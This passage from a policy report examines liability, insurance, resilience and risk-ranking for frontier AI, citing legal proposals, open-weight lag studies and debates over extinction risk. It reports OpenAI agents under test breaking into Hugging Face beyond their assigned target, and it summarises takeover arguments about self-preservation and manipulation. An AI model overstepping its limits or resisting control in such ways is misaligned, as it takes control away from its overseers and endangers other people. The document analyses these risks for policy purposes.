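A developer that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough capital from investors could not deploy its system. Weil admits that this makes his proposal partly a form of regulation. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and they can go bankrupt too. An insurer with $50 billion has little reason to care whether a claim is for $100 billion or $10 trillion, so the government would have to check that insurers could pay.

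Nuclear power offers a precedent. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes reactor operators buy insurance and caps their liability. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Congress decides what to do about any damage beyond that.

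Pooling gives each reactor owner a reason to care whether the others are safe. It also spreads the cost of an accident across more than 90 nuclear reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. If six developers split a $100 billion judgment equally, each would owe almost $17 billion. Developers also use similar methods, so the same fault could cause several accidents at once.

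The cap is harder to defend as a precaution. If developers could never owe more than $16 billion, they would owe only 1/625 of the damage from a $10 trillion disaster. According to Weil, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) suggested Price-Anderson as a possible model. He objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, and he thinks the nuclear approach makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. But without a cap, insurers might refuse to cover the most capable systems, and compulsory insurance would then halt their deployment. Advocates of a halt might welcome this, but it would undermine the claim that liability lets developers decide for themselves how to weigh risks against benefits.

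### Proof, delay and lost benefits

Victims must prove both that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused their injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, victims would have to show that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have withheld the model after seeing the result. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of reasonable claims. In cases about missing warnings, for instance, they may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. A federal appeals court has also held that if a negligent act makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. These rules help only after the victims have identified which of several models a terrorist consulted.

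Liability may reward developers for releasing open-weight models, which is the riskier kind of release. Developers cannot monitor other people's copies of these models, so victims would find it harder to trace an attack to one of those copies. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule reduces this perverse incentive because a court can treat publishing the weights as careless. Weil believes a developer could be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified copy of its model. He doubts that it could be liable if publishing the weights merely helped its rivals and pushed everyone to move faster, and he suggests that open-weight models may need direct regulation.

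Lawsuits can also take years, during which developers may release several generations of models. Weil replies that the expectation of liability matters more than the eventual judgment, and that a legislature can create this expectation by stating the rules in advance. This is convincing for a company that expects to exist, and to remain within reach of the courts, when the judgment is made. It is less convincing for a project that a government has taken over, or for foreign developers whose governments have not agreed to enforce American judgments.

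The dispute about innovation is partly about who receives the benefits of AI. Weil argues that strict liability discourages only activities whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise work that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan objects that developers receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a piece of code is worth $10 to society, earns the developer $1 and carries an expected $2 of harm from misuse. A strictly liable developer would refuse to provide it, even though society would gain $8. A general subsidy would not help, because the developer would receive the money whether or not it provided the code.

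One compromise would limit strict liability to exceptionally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could apply this limit consistently, since defenders and attackers both use the skill of finding flaws in code. The difficulty is real, but Weil's argument needs strict liability only for harms connected with a catastrophe, and developers already set thresholds for such capabilities. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) instead proposes that developers who obtain a private certificate should not be liable for their customers' misuse. This protection would be much like the immunity that California removed from SB 813.

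### Evidence for the courtroom

Liability can discourage the research that precaution depends on. A developer that studies a danger creates evidence that its model can cause harm and that its managers knew this, which may expose it to punitive damages. Under strict liability, research that helps prove causation is even more costly to the company, because victims do not also have to prove carelessness.

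Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report possible defects by email, because a victim's lawyer may show the message to a jury. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), in which a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank after the jury saw evidence from Ford's own crash tests. A manager who knows this case might order fewer tests.

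Disclosure duties can reverse the incentive. If the law requires developers to assess certain dangers and keep the results, a company that writes nothing down breaks the law. If courts could also compare developers' documents, as Casper and colleagues propose, a company that skipped a precaution its competitors used would have to explain why. Liability also gives developers a reason to take their reports seriously, since victims can use the reports against them in court.

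The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, and both sides already rely on evidence about safety testing. The parents allege that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged his suicide and that the company compressed months of planned safety tests into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly and points to its published safety results.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to strengthen the connection. Developers that caused harm could owe extra damages if they had failed to investigate and disclose the risk or to hire independent experts to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, their directors could be personally liable for the same failures. Even with these measures, he thinks governments need to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs. In 2024 he thought such regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind as dangerous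 capabilities began to emerge.

### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help victims prove negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

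The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) remains in force and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, and therefore AI systems. The manufacturer is liable without fault for death, injury and certain damage to property or data, but the victim must still show that the product was defective. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The 1985 law let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, and the new directive removes that option.

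The directive helps individual victims more than it deters catastrophes. It does not require developers to buy insurance, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also generally lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Weil wants strict liability mainly because of such undiscovered dangers. Product liability may also not cover accidents before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and Ramakrishnan notes that American product law does not cover systems that escape from testing, whereas negligence law does.

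The United States has no comparable federal law, so state courts apply their own rules to most claims. Members of Congress have proposed both narrowing and expanding developers' liability. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers who publish technical documentation from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs or inadequate warnings.

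Rhode Island legislators proposed a bill in 2025 that would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the AI system. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care.

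## The case for resilience and against restricting development

Bans, thresholds, disclosure rules and liability all put pressure on AI developers. Some critics of precaution think governments should pay more attention to the software makers, hospitals and DNA suppliers that an attacker would have to get past. Others object to restrictions in general and want anyone who proposes one to prove that it is needed. The two groups often oppose the same bills, but only the first wants governments to do a great deal of work.

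Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to the first group. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI will change society slowly because organisations take decades to adopt new technology. In a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, also for the institute, they acknowledged that this does not protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker need not wait for organisations to change. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) had asked whether AI is normal, and they understood him to conclude that its unpredictable abilities justify "extraordinary" regulation. They argued that the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and that governments can do much to help the defenders.

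### Stopping an attack after the model has helped

An attacker trying to steal an employee's password might use AI to search social media, choose a target and write a personalised email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish a fraudster from a marketing department. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that refusals built into a model will either obstruct legitimate users or fail against determined attackers. They would put the main defences between the model and the victim.

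| Attack | What the attacker must do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Get the email to the employee | Filters that detect suspicious messages |
| Phishing | Lure the employee to a fake website | Browser protections and staff training |
| Phishing | Use the stolen password | Security features of the operating system |
| Software attack | Find a flaw before its maker does | AI-assisted testing, and rewards for people who report flaws |
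| Software attack | Use a flaw that its maker has already fixed | Faster installation of updates |
| Biological weapon | Order synthetic DNA | Screening by suppliers |
| Biological weapon | Obtain dangerous materials and equipment | Tracking and restricted access |

These defences work no matter which model the attacker used, or whether he used one at all. Take the imaginary government that would tolerate one AI-assisted epidemic in 10,000 years, but whose analyst estimated one in 1,000. If suppliers' screening stopped nine in ten of the attackers who would otherwise succeed, the estimate would fall to the limit without any change to the models. (It would still be made of guesses, and a few suppliers that did not screen their orders could undo much of the gain.)

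Software security is the best precedent for this approach. Anyone can download fuzzers, testing programs that feed software unusual inputs until it fails, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. The same may happen with AI. Anthropic gave trusted partners early use of its Claude Mythos Preview model through a programme called Glasswing. The Decoder reports that the programme has uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws. But fuzzers mostly find flaws, whereas the latest models can also turn them into working attacks, so the precedent may be too reassuring. Biology is harder still because the human body can't be patched like software, so defenders depend heavily on stopping attackers before they have a weapon.

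### What a resilient society would do

Resilience, for Narayanan and Kapoor, includes preparing for shocks that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a model's weights. A resilient society would make harm less likely after such a shock, and less severe if it came. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sorts the measures into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets.
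- Building the capacity to respond: research on risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
- Defences that help however AI develops: early warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reports, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Spreading access and control: open-weight releases, competition between developers, and several regulators instead of one.

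Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. Many of these measures also appear in the disclosure duties that Casper and colleagues propose, so people who disagree about superintelligence could still support them. The fourth group is more controversial because it would prevent a few companies from controlling powerful AI but could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. That is sensible advice for competition policy, but a government that changed its mind about open-weight models could not withdraw the ones already published.

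### When an intervention is extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject every restriction. Their reply to Thompson describes a spectrum, on which an intervention becomes more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of anticipated harm. This counts for more if a less restrictive measure, such as better defences, could deal with the risk.
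2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, for example a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An emergency presidential order that blocked a model's release before the model had done any harm would meet all three criteria. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would meet the first two but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor put voluntary pre-release testing low on the spectrum and consider chip export controls modest.

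The first criterion is close to the European Commission's condition that officials consider less restrictive alternatives. The second criterion fits misuse but not loss of control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the test itself and no criminal had misused its product, so a law restricting such tests would have applied to the party responsible.

### The argument against nonproliferation

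Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. For example, a government might license developers or ban open-weight models.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any government could enforce limits on AI development for long. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, continuing inspections and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent physical bottleneck in AI. The methods are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper, so restrictions would have to become harsher over time. They therefore ask advocates of restrictions to say now where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict the movement of researchers between countries.

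Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about bottlenecks is too strong. MIRI's researchers base their proposed agreement on AI chips because very few companies can make them and inspectors can count them. The claim is more convincing for models that already exist, because their weights can be copied as a file.

Another objection is that nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. Suppose one barrier, such as a rule that keeps a model from the public, stops 95 of every 100 attackers. If somebody leaks the weights, all 100 get through. Now suppose society instead has four independent defences, each of which stops 60% of the attackers who reach it. About three of the 100 get past all four, and if one defence fails completely, about six do. This advantage depends on the defences being independent. An AI system that could deceive a bank's staff, software and auditors equally well would weaken all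 of them at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor also fear the concentration of power. With fewer developers, more products would rely on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would affect all the products built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the staff of the remaining companies would have the deep access that some safety research requires. Narayanan and Kapoor understand why the policy appeals to anyone who expects superintelligence, since governments could watch a handful of companies more easily.

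### How many months restriction buys

In their reply to Thompson, they claim that the gap between the best models and the publicly available ones is "at most a few months, not years". If so, keeping a model private gives society only a short time before somebody publishes one about as good.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested this claim by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January to May 2026, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. This test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the statistical resamplings. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. Even that may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests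 their developers have not seen, and companies sometimes hold back their best models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched a closed model from February 2026 on 70 separate tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated attacks against whole networks. The table adds a later estimate from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and one by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder reported.

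| What researchers compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Separate cyber tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| Simulated attacks on networks (AISI) | Almost 7 months |
| Offensive cyber ability (The Decoder, on Lyptus Research) | 5.7 months |
| Cyber ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim of a lag of "a few months" holds up fairly well, although in cybersecurity the lag is now about half a year. The trend is unclear, because AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cyber ability had shrunk from between six and ten months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose slightly, from three months to four. AISI also warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and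 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

These figures describe a world in which developers may publish their model weights. They roughly measure what a single company gains by holding back a model, or what the United States gains by restricting its own companies while Chinese developers continue to publish. They do not measure what a coalition including China could gain by also restricting open-weight models, which might be much more if the coalition could enforce the restriction.

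### Putting the burden of proof on restriction

The second group of critics starts from the value of innovation. The philosopher Max More proposed the *proactionary principle* as an alternative to the precautionary one. He considers people's freedom to innovate highly valuable, even critical, to humanity, so he argues that anyone who wants to restrict a technology must justify doing so. They should rely on the available science instead of popular fears, count the opportunities a restriction would destroy, and choose measures proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

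Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied similar reasoning to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. They argued that most innovations do far more good than harm and that governments should generally encourage them. The investor Martin Casado also places the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, insisting that they first understand the marginal risk.

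President Trump has said he opposes controls on AI, but American policy has been less consistent. The United States restricts exports of AI chips, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying case of government control over an AI company.

Whether the company with the conflicting virus tests could release its model would depend on who bears the burden of proof. The company would have to restrict the model under the Wingspread version of precaution, but could release it under the proactionary principle because nobody can show that it is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would also want to know whether DNA suppliers screen their orders, and they would use any delay to improve the screening.

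The case for letting the company go ahead is that people lose the model's benefits while they wait. If the model would also help doctors save 20,000 lives a year, then holding it back for a year to finish the study would mean 20,000 more deaths, as permanent as those in any disaster. If the feared epidemic would kill a million people, waiting saves lives on average only if it lowers the probability of the epidemic by more than 2 percentage points. If the epidemic would kill a billion, a reduction of more than 0.002 points is enough. The argument is therefore strong against restrictions that guard against limited harm, but becomes much weaker as the possible disaster grows. It also assumes that the company must release the model to everyone or to nobody. If vetted doctors could use it during the study, far fewer people would die because of the delay.

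The benefits of a technology are often hard to foresee, so they are easy to overlook when deciding whether to restrict it. In the 1990s the US government imposed export controls on encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read encrypted messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor use this history as a warning against extraordinary intervention. It also supports More's argument, because officials weighing the risks of encryption in the early 1990s could hardly have known how much commerce would come to depend on it. But the government could still reverse its mistake after several years, and encryption was never a plausible cause of human extinction.

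### Harm without recovery

Critics of resilience correctly object that nobody can recover from a disaster that leaves no survivors, but Narayanan and Kapoor's programme also includes preventive measures. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, can stop an epidemic from starting. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the same downstream defences would protect against AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, though they consider the catastrophic form of this danger speculative.

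That belief depends on how capable the systems become. A secure power grid may withstand an AI agent about as skilled as a good human hacker, but it is much less likely to withstand one that finds attacks no human has thought of. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, replies that it expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. It thinks the resulting models would make arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. If it is right, defences designed for today's attackers would give little protection, and the open-weight releases in Narayanan and Kapoor's fourth group would have made matters worse.

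Narayanan and Kapoor, the best-known defenders of resilience, have conceded part of this. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), which they wrote with members of the *AI 2027* group, describes what both sides accept. According to its abstract, they agree that alignment remains unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that somebody must prevent AI from repeatedly improving itself without monitoring. The last point is a restriction on development itself, in a case where better defences might come too late.

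### Whether defences can be ready in time

Half a year is very little time for many of the organisations that need protection. Most cyberattacks exploit known flaws that the victims have not yet fixed, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains. Installing an update often means testing it first and shutting systems down. Anthropic warns that anyone who has not yet installed a fix faces a much larger threat than before, because a capable model can use the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could already turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes.

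The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives both sides of the resulting dispute. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. A critic of the open release of dangerous capabilities calls his claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that open-weight models can help a technology company with skilled engineers, but a small hospital may have nobody who could use one in an emergency.

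A temporary restriction could help such a hospital. If the hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable software, and attackers can download a dangerous model after six months, it is exposed for the remaining six. Keeping the model from attackers for another three months would halve that period. Meanwhile, defenders could use the restricted model to find and repair flaws, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

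Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for short restrictions. In their reply to Thompson, they write that limiting access "might be helpful in the short run", and that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. They also admit that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, and that government help might have reduced the damage. They object to relying on restrictions while neglecting defences.

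Their own account of American government shows how likely that neglect is. Better defences require Congress to fund them, agencies to work together, and thousands of schools, hospitals and local governments to change how they operate. Narayanan and Kapoor call the federal government's record on resilience underwhelming. Issuing an executive order against a few AI companies is much easier. Shortly before the two wrote their reply, members of Congress urged the government to coordinate better on cyber risks, but only in a letter.

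## Which risks should come first: four answers

Congress can fund only some of the defences that schools and hospitals need, and a regulator can investigate only some of the companies it oversees. Any government that wants to act on AI must therefore decide which harms to prevent first. People who agree about precaution may still disagree about the order, often because they rank risks by different criteria.

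### Five criteria and two invented risks

The most familiar criterion is expected harm, or likelihood times impact. Some people look first at whether humanity could recover. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) describes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures a risk by its scope (how many people it affects) and its severity (how badly it affects them). An existential risk is extreme in both, because it would affect all or almost all future generations.

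A third criterion is how much action would help, since a modest danger with a cheap remedy may deserve money more than a huge one that nobody knows how to reduce. People also ask whether others are neglecting the risk, because the first ten researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the next ten. Finally, they ask who would bear the harm.

Imagine two risks. Faulty hospital software gives emergency patients the wrong priority and causes 1,000 deaths a year, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. There is also a one-in-a-million chance each year that an AI system will escape control and kill all eight billion people.

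| Criterion | Hospital software | Extinction | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood times impact | 1,000 deaths a year | 8,000 expected deaths a year | Extinction |
| Irreversibility | Hospitals can replace the software | Nobody survives to correct the mistake | Extinction |
| Effect of another $100 million a year | Prevents 500 deaths a year | Lowers the risk by 1%, preventing 80 expected deaths a year | Hospital software |
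| Neglect | Hospitals already spend $500 million a year on it | Researchers spend $10 million a year on it | Extinction |
| Who bears it | Mostly poor patients | Everyone | Hospital software |

The order depends on both the criterion and the assumptions. If the chance of extinction is one in ten million, the expected deaths fall to 800 a year and the hospital software comes first on likelihood times impact. If we also count 800 billion people who would otherwise have lived in the future, the same $100 million saves about 8,000 expected lives by reducing the original extinction risk, so extinction comes first on the third criterion too. Neglect is mainly a sign of how much extra money would achieve, and here it is misleading because researchers don't yet know how to spend the money well.

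### Loss of control, because it may be final

The main reason for putting loss of control first, even if it is less likely than other harms, is that it might be permanent. After most disasters, survivors can still vote, sue or rebuild, but people who lost control of a superintelligent system might never regain it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that if such systems do pose an existential risk, humanity probably has only one chance to respond correctly.

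Vold and Harris set out the reasoning behind the fear in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. People could build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and might then be unable to control it.
2. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. A very capable system could have almost any aim, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis.
3. Almost any aim gives a system reasons to acquire resources, improve itself and keep itself running. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
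4. People could therefore build a system that they cannot control and that threatens their survival.

In a thought experiment credited to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, someone asks an AI system to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. The system endangers humans, without any malice towards them, by taking over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job.

However, these steps show only that such a system is possible. Vold and Harris deliberately assign no probability to it, and they describe several ways the danger might not arise. Engineers might design systems with no motive to improve themselves, or every kind of intelligence might run into problems that grow too complex to solve. The argument is a good reason to study loss of control, but ranking that risk above more likely dangers would require further evidence or a decision to give great weight to the fact that the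 loss would be permanent.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add, in a 2023 *Noema* essay, that people would have many chances to intervene. AI systems depend on humans for electricity, chips and cables. A system could do without humans only after people had automated mining, shipping, construction and much else, and they could reconsider at each stage. Swoboda and colleagues reply that this underestimates a superintelligent system, which might manipulate people into supplying what it needed. They have more confidence in people's chances to intervene before anyone builds such a system.

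The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face partly supports each side. OpenAI's agents attacked a target that nobody had given them, even though there was no superintelligence or automated economy, so a limited loss of control is no longer hypothetical. But the agents depended on computers that people could turn off.

### Misuse, because the route to harm is concrete

Misuse requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with its own goals, because some people already want to do great harm. Those who put it first can also cite a 2022 demonstration, recounted by Swoboda and colleagues, in which researchers showed that an AI system designed to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Language models may now help with instructions for making weapons, and made-to-order DNA is becoming cheaper.

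Wider access to expertise matters because it raises the chance that someone willing to make a biological weapon is also able to. Suppose that one person in a million would make one if able to, and that willingness and ability are unrelated. If 10,000 people have the skill, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.01, so there is probably nobody. If AI gives ten million people the skill, the expected number is ten.

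Misuse also does well on the third criterion. Suppliers can screen DNA orders and developers can block dangerous requests today, but nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. A government that put misuse first could start work immediately and see fairly soon whether its measures were working.

But someone with a computer-generated list of toxic molecules still has to make a weapon and deliver it. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and they prefer defences that work with or without AI. They are right about the defences, but a government should still give the risk a higher priority if AI greatly increases the number of people capable of an attack, because it would need those defences sooner and with fewer gaps.

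Misuse ranks lower on finality. Vold and Harris point out that a disaster causes extinction directly only if it reaches everyone, and that experts consider extinction relatively unlikely even after a nuclear war. An engineered epidemic could kill many millions and still leave survivors who could recover. Someone who cares most about humanity's long-term future may therefore put loss of control first, while someone who wants to prevent mass death in the next few years may put misuse first, even if they agree on all the probabilities.

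### Present harms, because they are certain and unequal

Some AI systems have already failed in ways that can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. We can understand why this matters and what to do about it without a theory of superintelligence.

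People who put such harms first also object to how companies talk about extinction. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* about the risks of large language models, questions the credibility of people who switch from praising AI to warning of its dangers. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she regards the extinction narrative as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a similar complaint by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, who want to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

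Another argument appeals to justice. A patient whose hospital buys faulty software didn't choose it, and the people who did may never need that hospital. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends this argument to whole countries. It objects that rich countries' concern about extinction can reduce hypothetical future suffering while ignoring actual suffering, and it cites misinformation in Kenya that predates large language models. Poorer countries would suffer from extinction too, but they also suffer from harms that rich countries can more easily overlook, which is a reason to give them a say in ranking the risks.

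The *Noema* essay adds the practical argument that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, an existential risk on which humanity spends relatively little because it is so unlikely. They support some research into the risk of extinction by AI, but they don't think it should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

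The asteroid comparison presupposes much of what it is meant to show. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from craters and orbits, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligent AI. Richards and colleagues expect clear signs if the danger becomes more credible, so in effect they would put present harms first until those signs appear. That makes their position more reasonable, but they would have to revise it if the signs appeared. The position is also risky if the signs might come too late.

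They also claim that work on extinction may get in the way of work on known harms, but not the reverse. This seems wrong. Swoboda and colleagues note that removing biased and abusive text from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about existential risk. An engineer who spends a year on that task can't spend that year on controlling agents.

### Structural harms, because slow erosion can end in catastrophe

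*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that ordinary harms today can lead to a catastrophe later. A *decisive* risk is the chance of one abrupt event that causes extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An *accumulative* risk is the chance that many smaller harms will weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch everyone, and fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust the authorities riot. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have repaired its power grids and recovered.

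Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. For decades banks kept less and less cash in reserve, and nothing seemed wrong as long as a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Once reserves had fallen far enough, a shock could bring down the whole system. A small accident may therefore not warn us in time, since a society could absorb small shocks until shortly before it collapsed.

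Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is much more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere within months. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since the world recovered from most of the pandemic's disruption. The step from a global crisis to an irreversible one is the least certain part of her argument.

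*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that could happen without a final shock. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well at present partly because they cannot function without them. About 60% of America's national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

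AI could remove this dependence in several stages:

1. A company lets AI make its decisions because it is faster and cheaper. Competitors that insist on close human oversight lose business.
2. People earn less from work, so they have less to spend and companies have less reason to cater to them.
3. Governments raise their money from AI profits instead of wages, and use AI to do the work of officials and police. They have less reason to listen to citizens, who find it harder to protest effectively.
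4. Companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public support for more automation, which repeats the process.

Every AI system in this scenario could do exactly what its owner asked, so testing each model for disobedience would not reveal the problem. One obvious remedy is for the government to support its citizens with the profits of AI, but they would then depend on it for their income while it depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

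*Gradual Disempowerment* counts a lasting loss of control over our future as a catastrophe even if people remain rich, and warns that AI systems might eventually outbid humans for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a more precise criterion. Humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it, so a century of bad government would not qualify if people could still end it.

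*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI assistants, offers some early evidence about the disempowerment of individuals. Some assistants wrote complete scripts for difficult personal decisions, and users appeared to follow them word for word. Among conversations that users had given feedback on, the potential for this sort of disempowerment became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. The finding deserves attention, but letting a chatbot word a difficult letter is far from losing control of an economy, since the person still has a vote and perhaps a job.

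Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more basic objection to both gradual scenarios. He argues that they include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance people usually put up when a technology threatens them. Workers organise, voters change governments, and fear of AI can change events before the technology arrives. The employees' letter and the congressional bills of 2026 are examples of such resistance. *Gradual Disempowerment* does discuss protest, but argues that it will lose its force as companies and governments come to need people less. If so, resistance will work best early, while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders.

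Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar ranking without expecting an existential catastrophe. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, then inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press become "far more important" than rogue superintelligence, because these harms come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. They cite the harsh working conditions and exploitation of the Industrial Revolution. They worry about "the current path of capitalism", while Kasirzadeh's scenario still relies heavily on attackers. Their argument depends on AI remaining a tool under human control.

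### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why we should not care about both. We can easily care about both, but the claim that one distracts from the other is more serious when it concerns limited resources, such as ministers' time and research grants.

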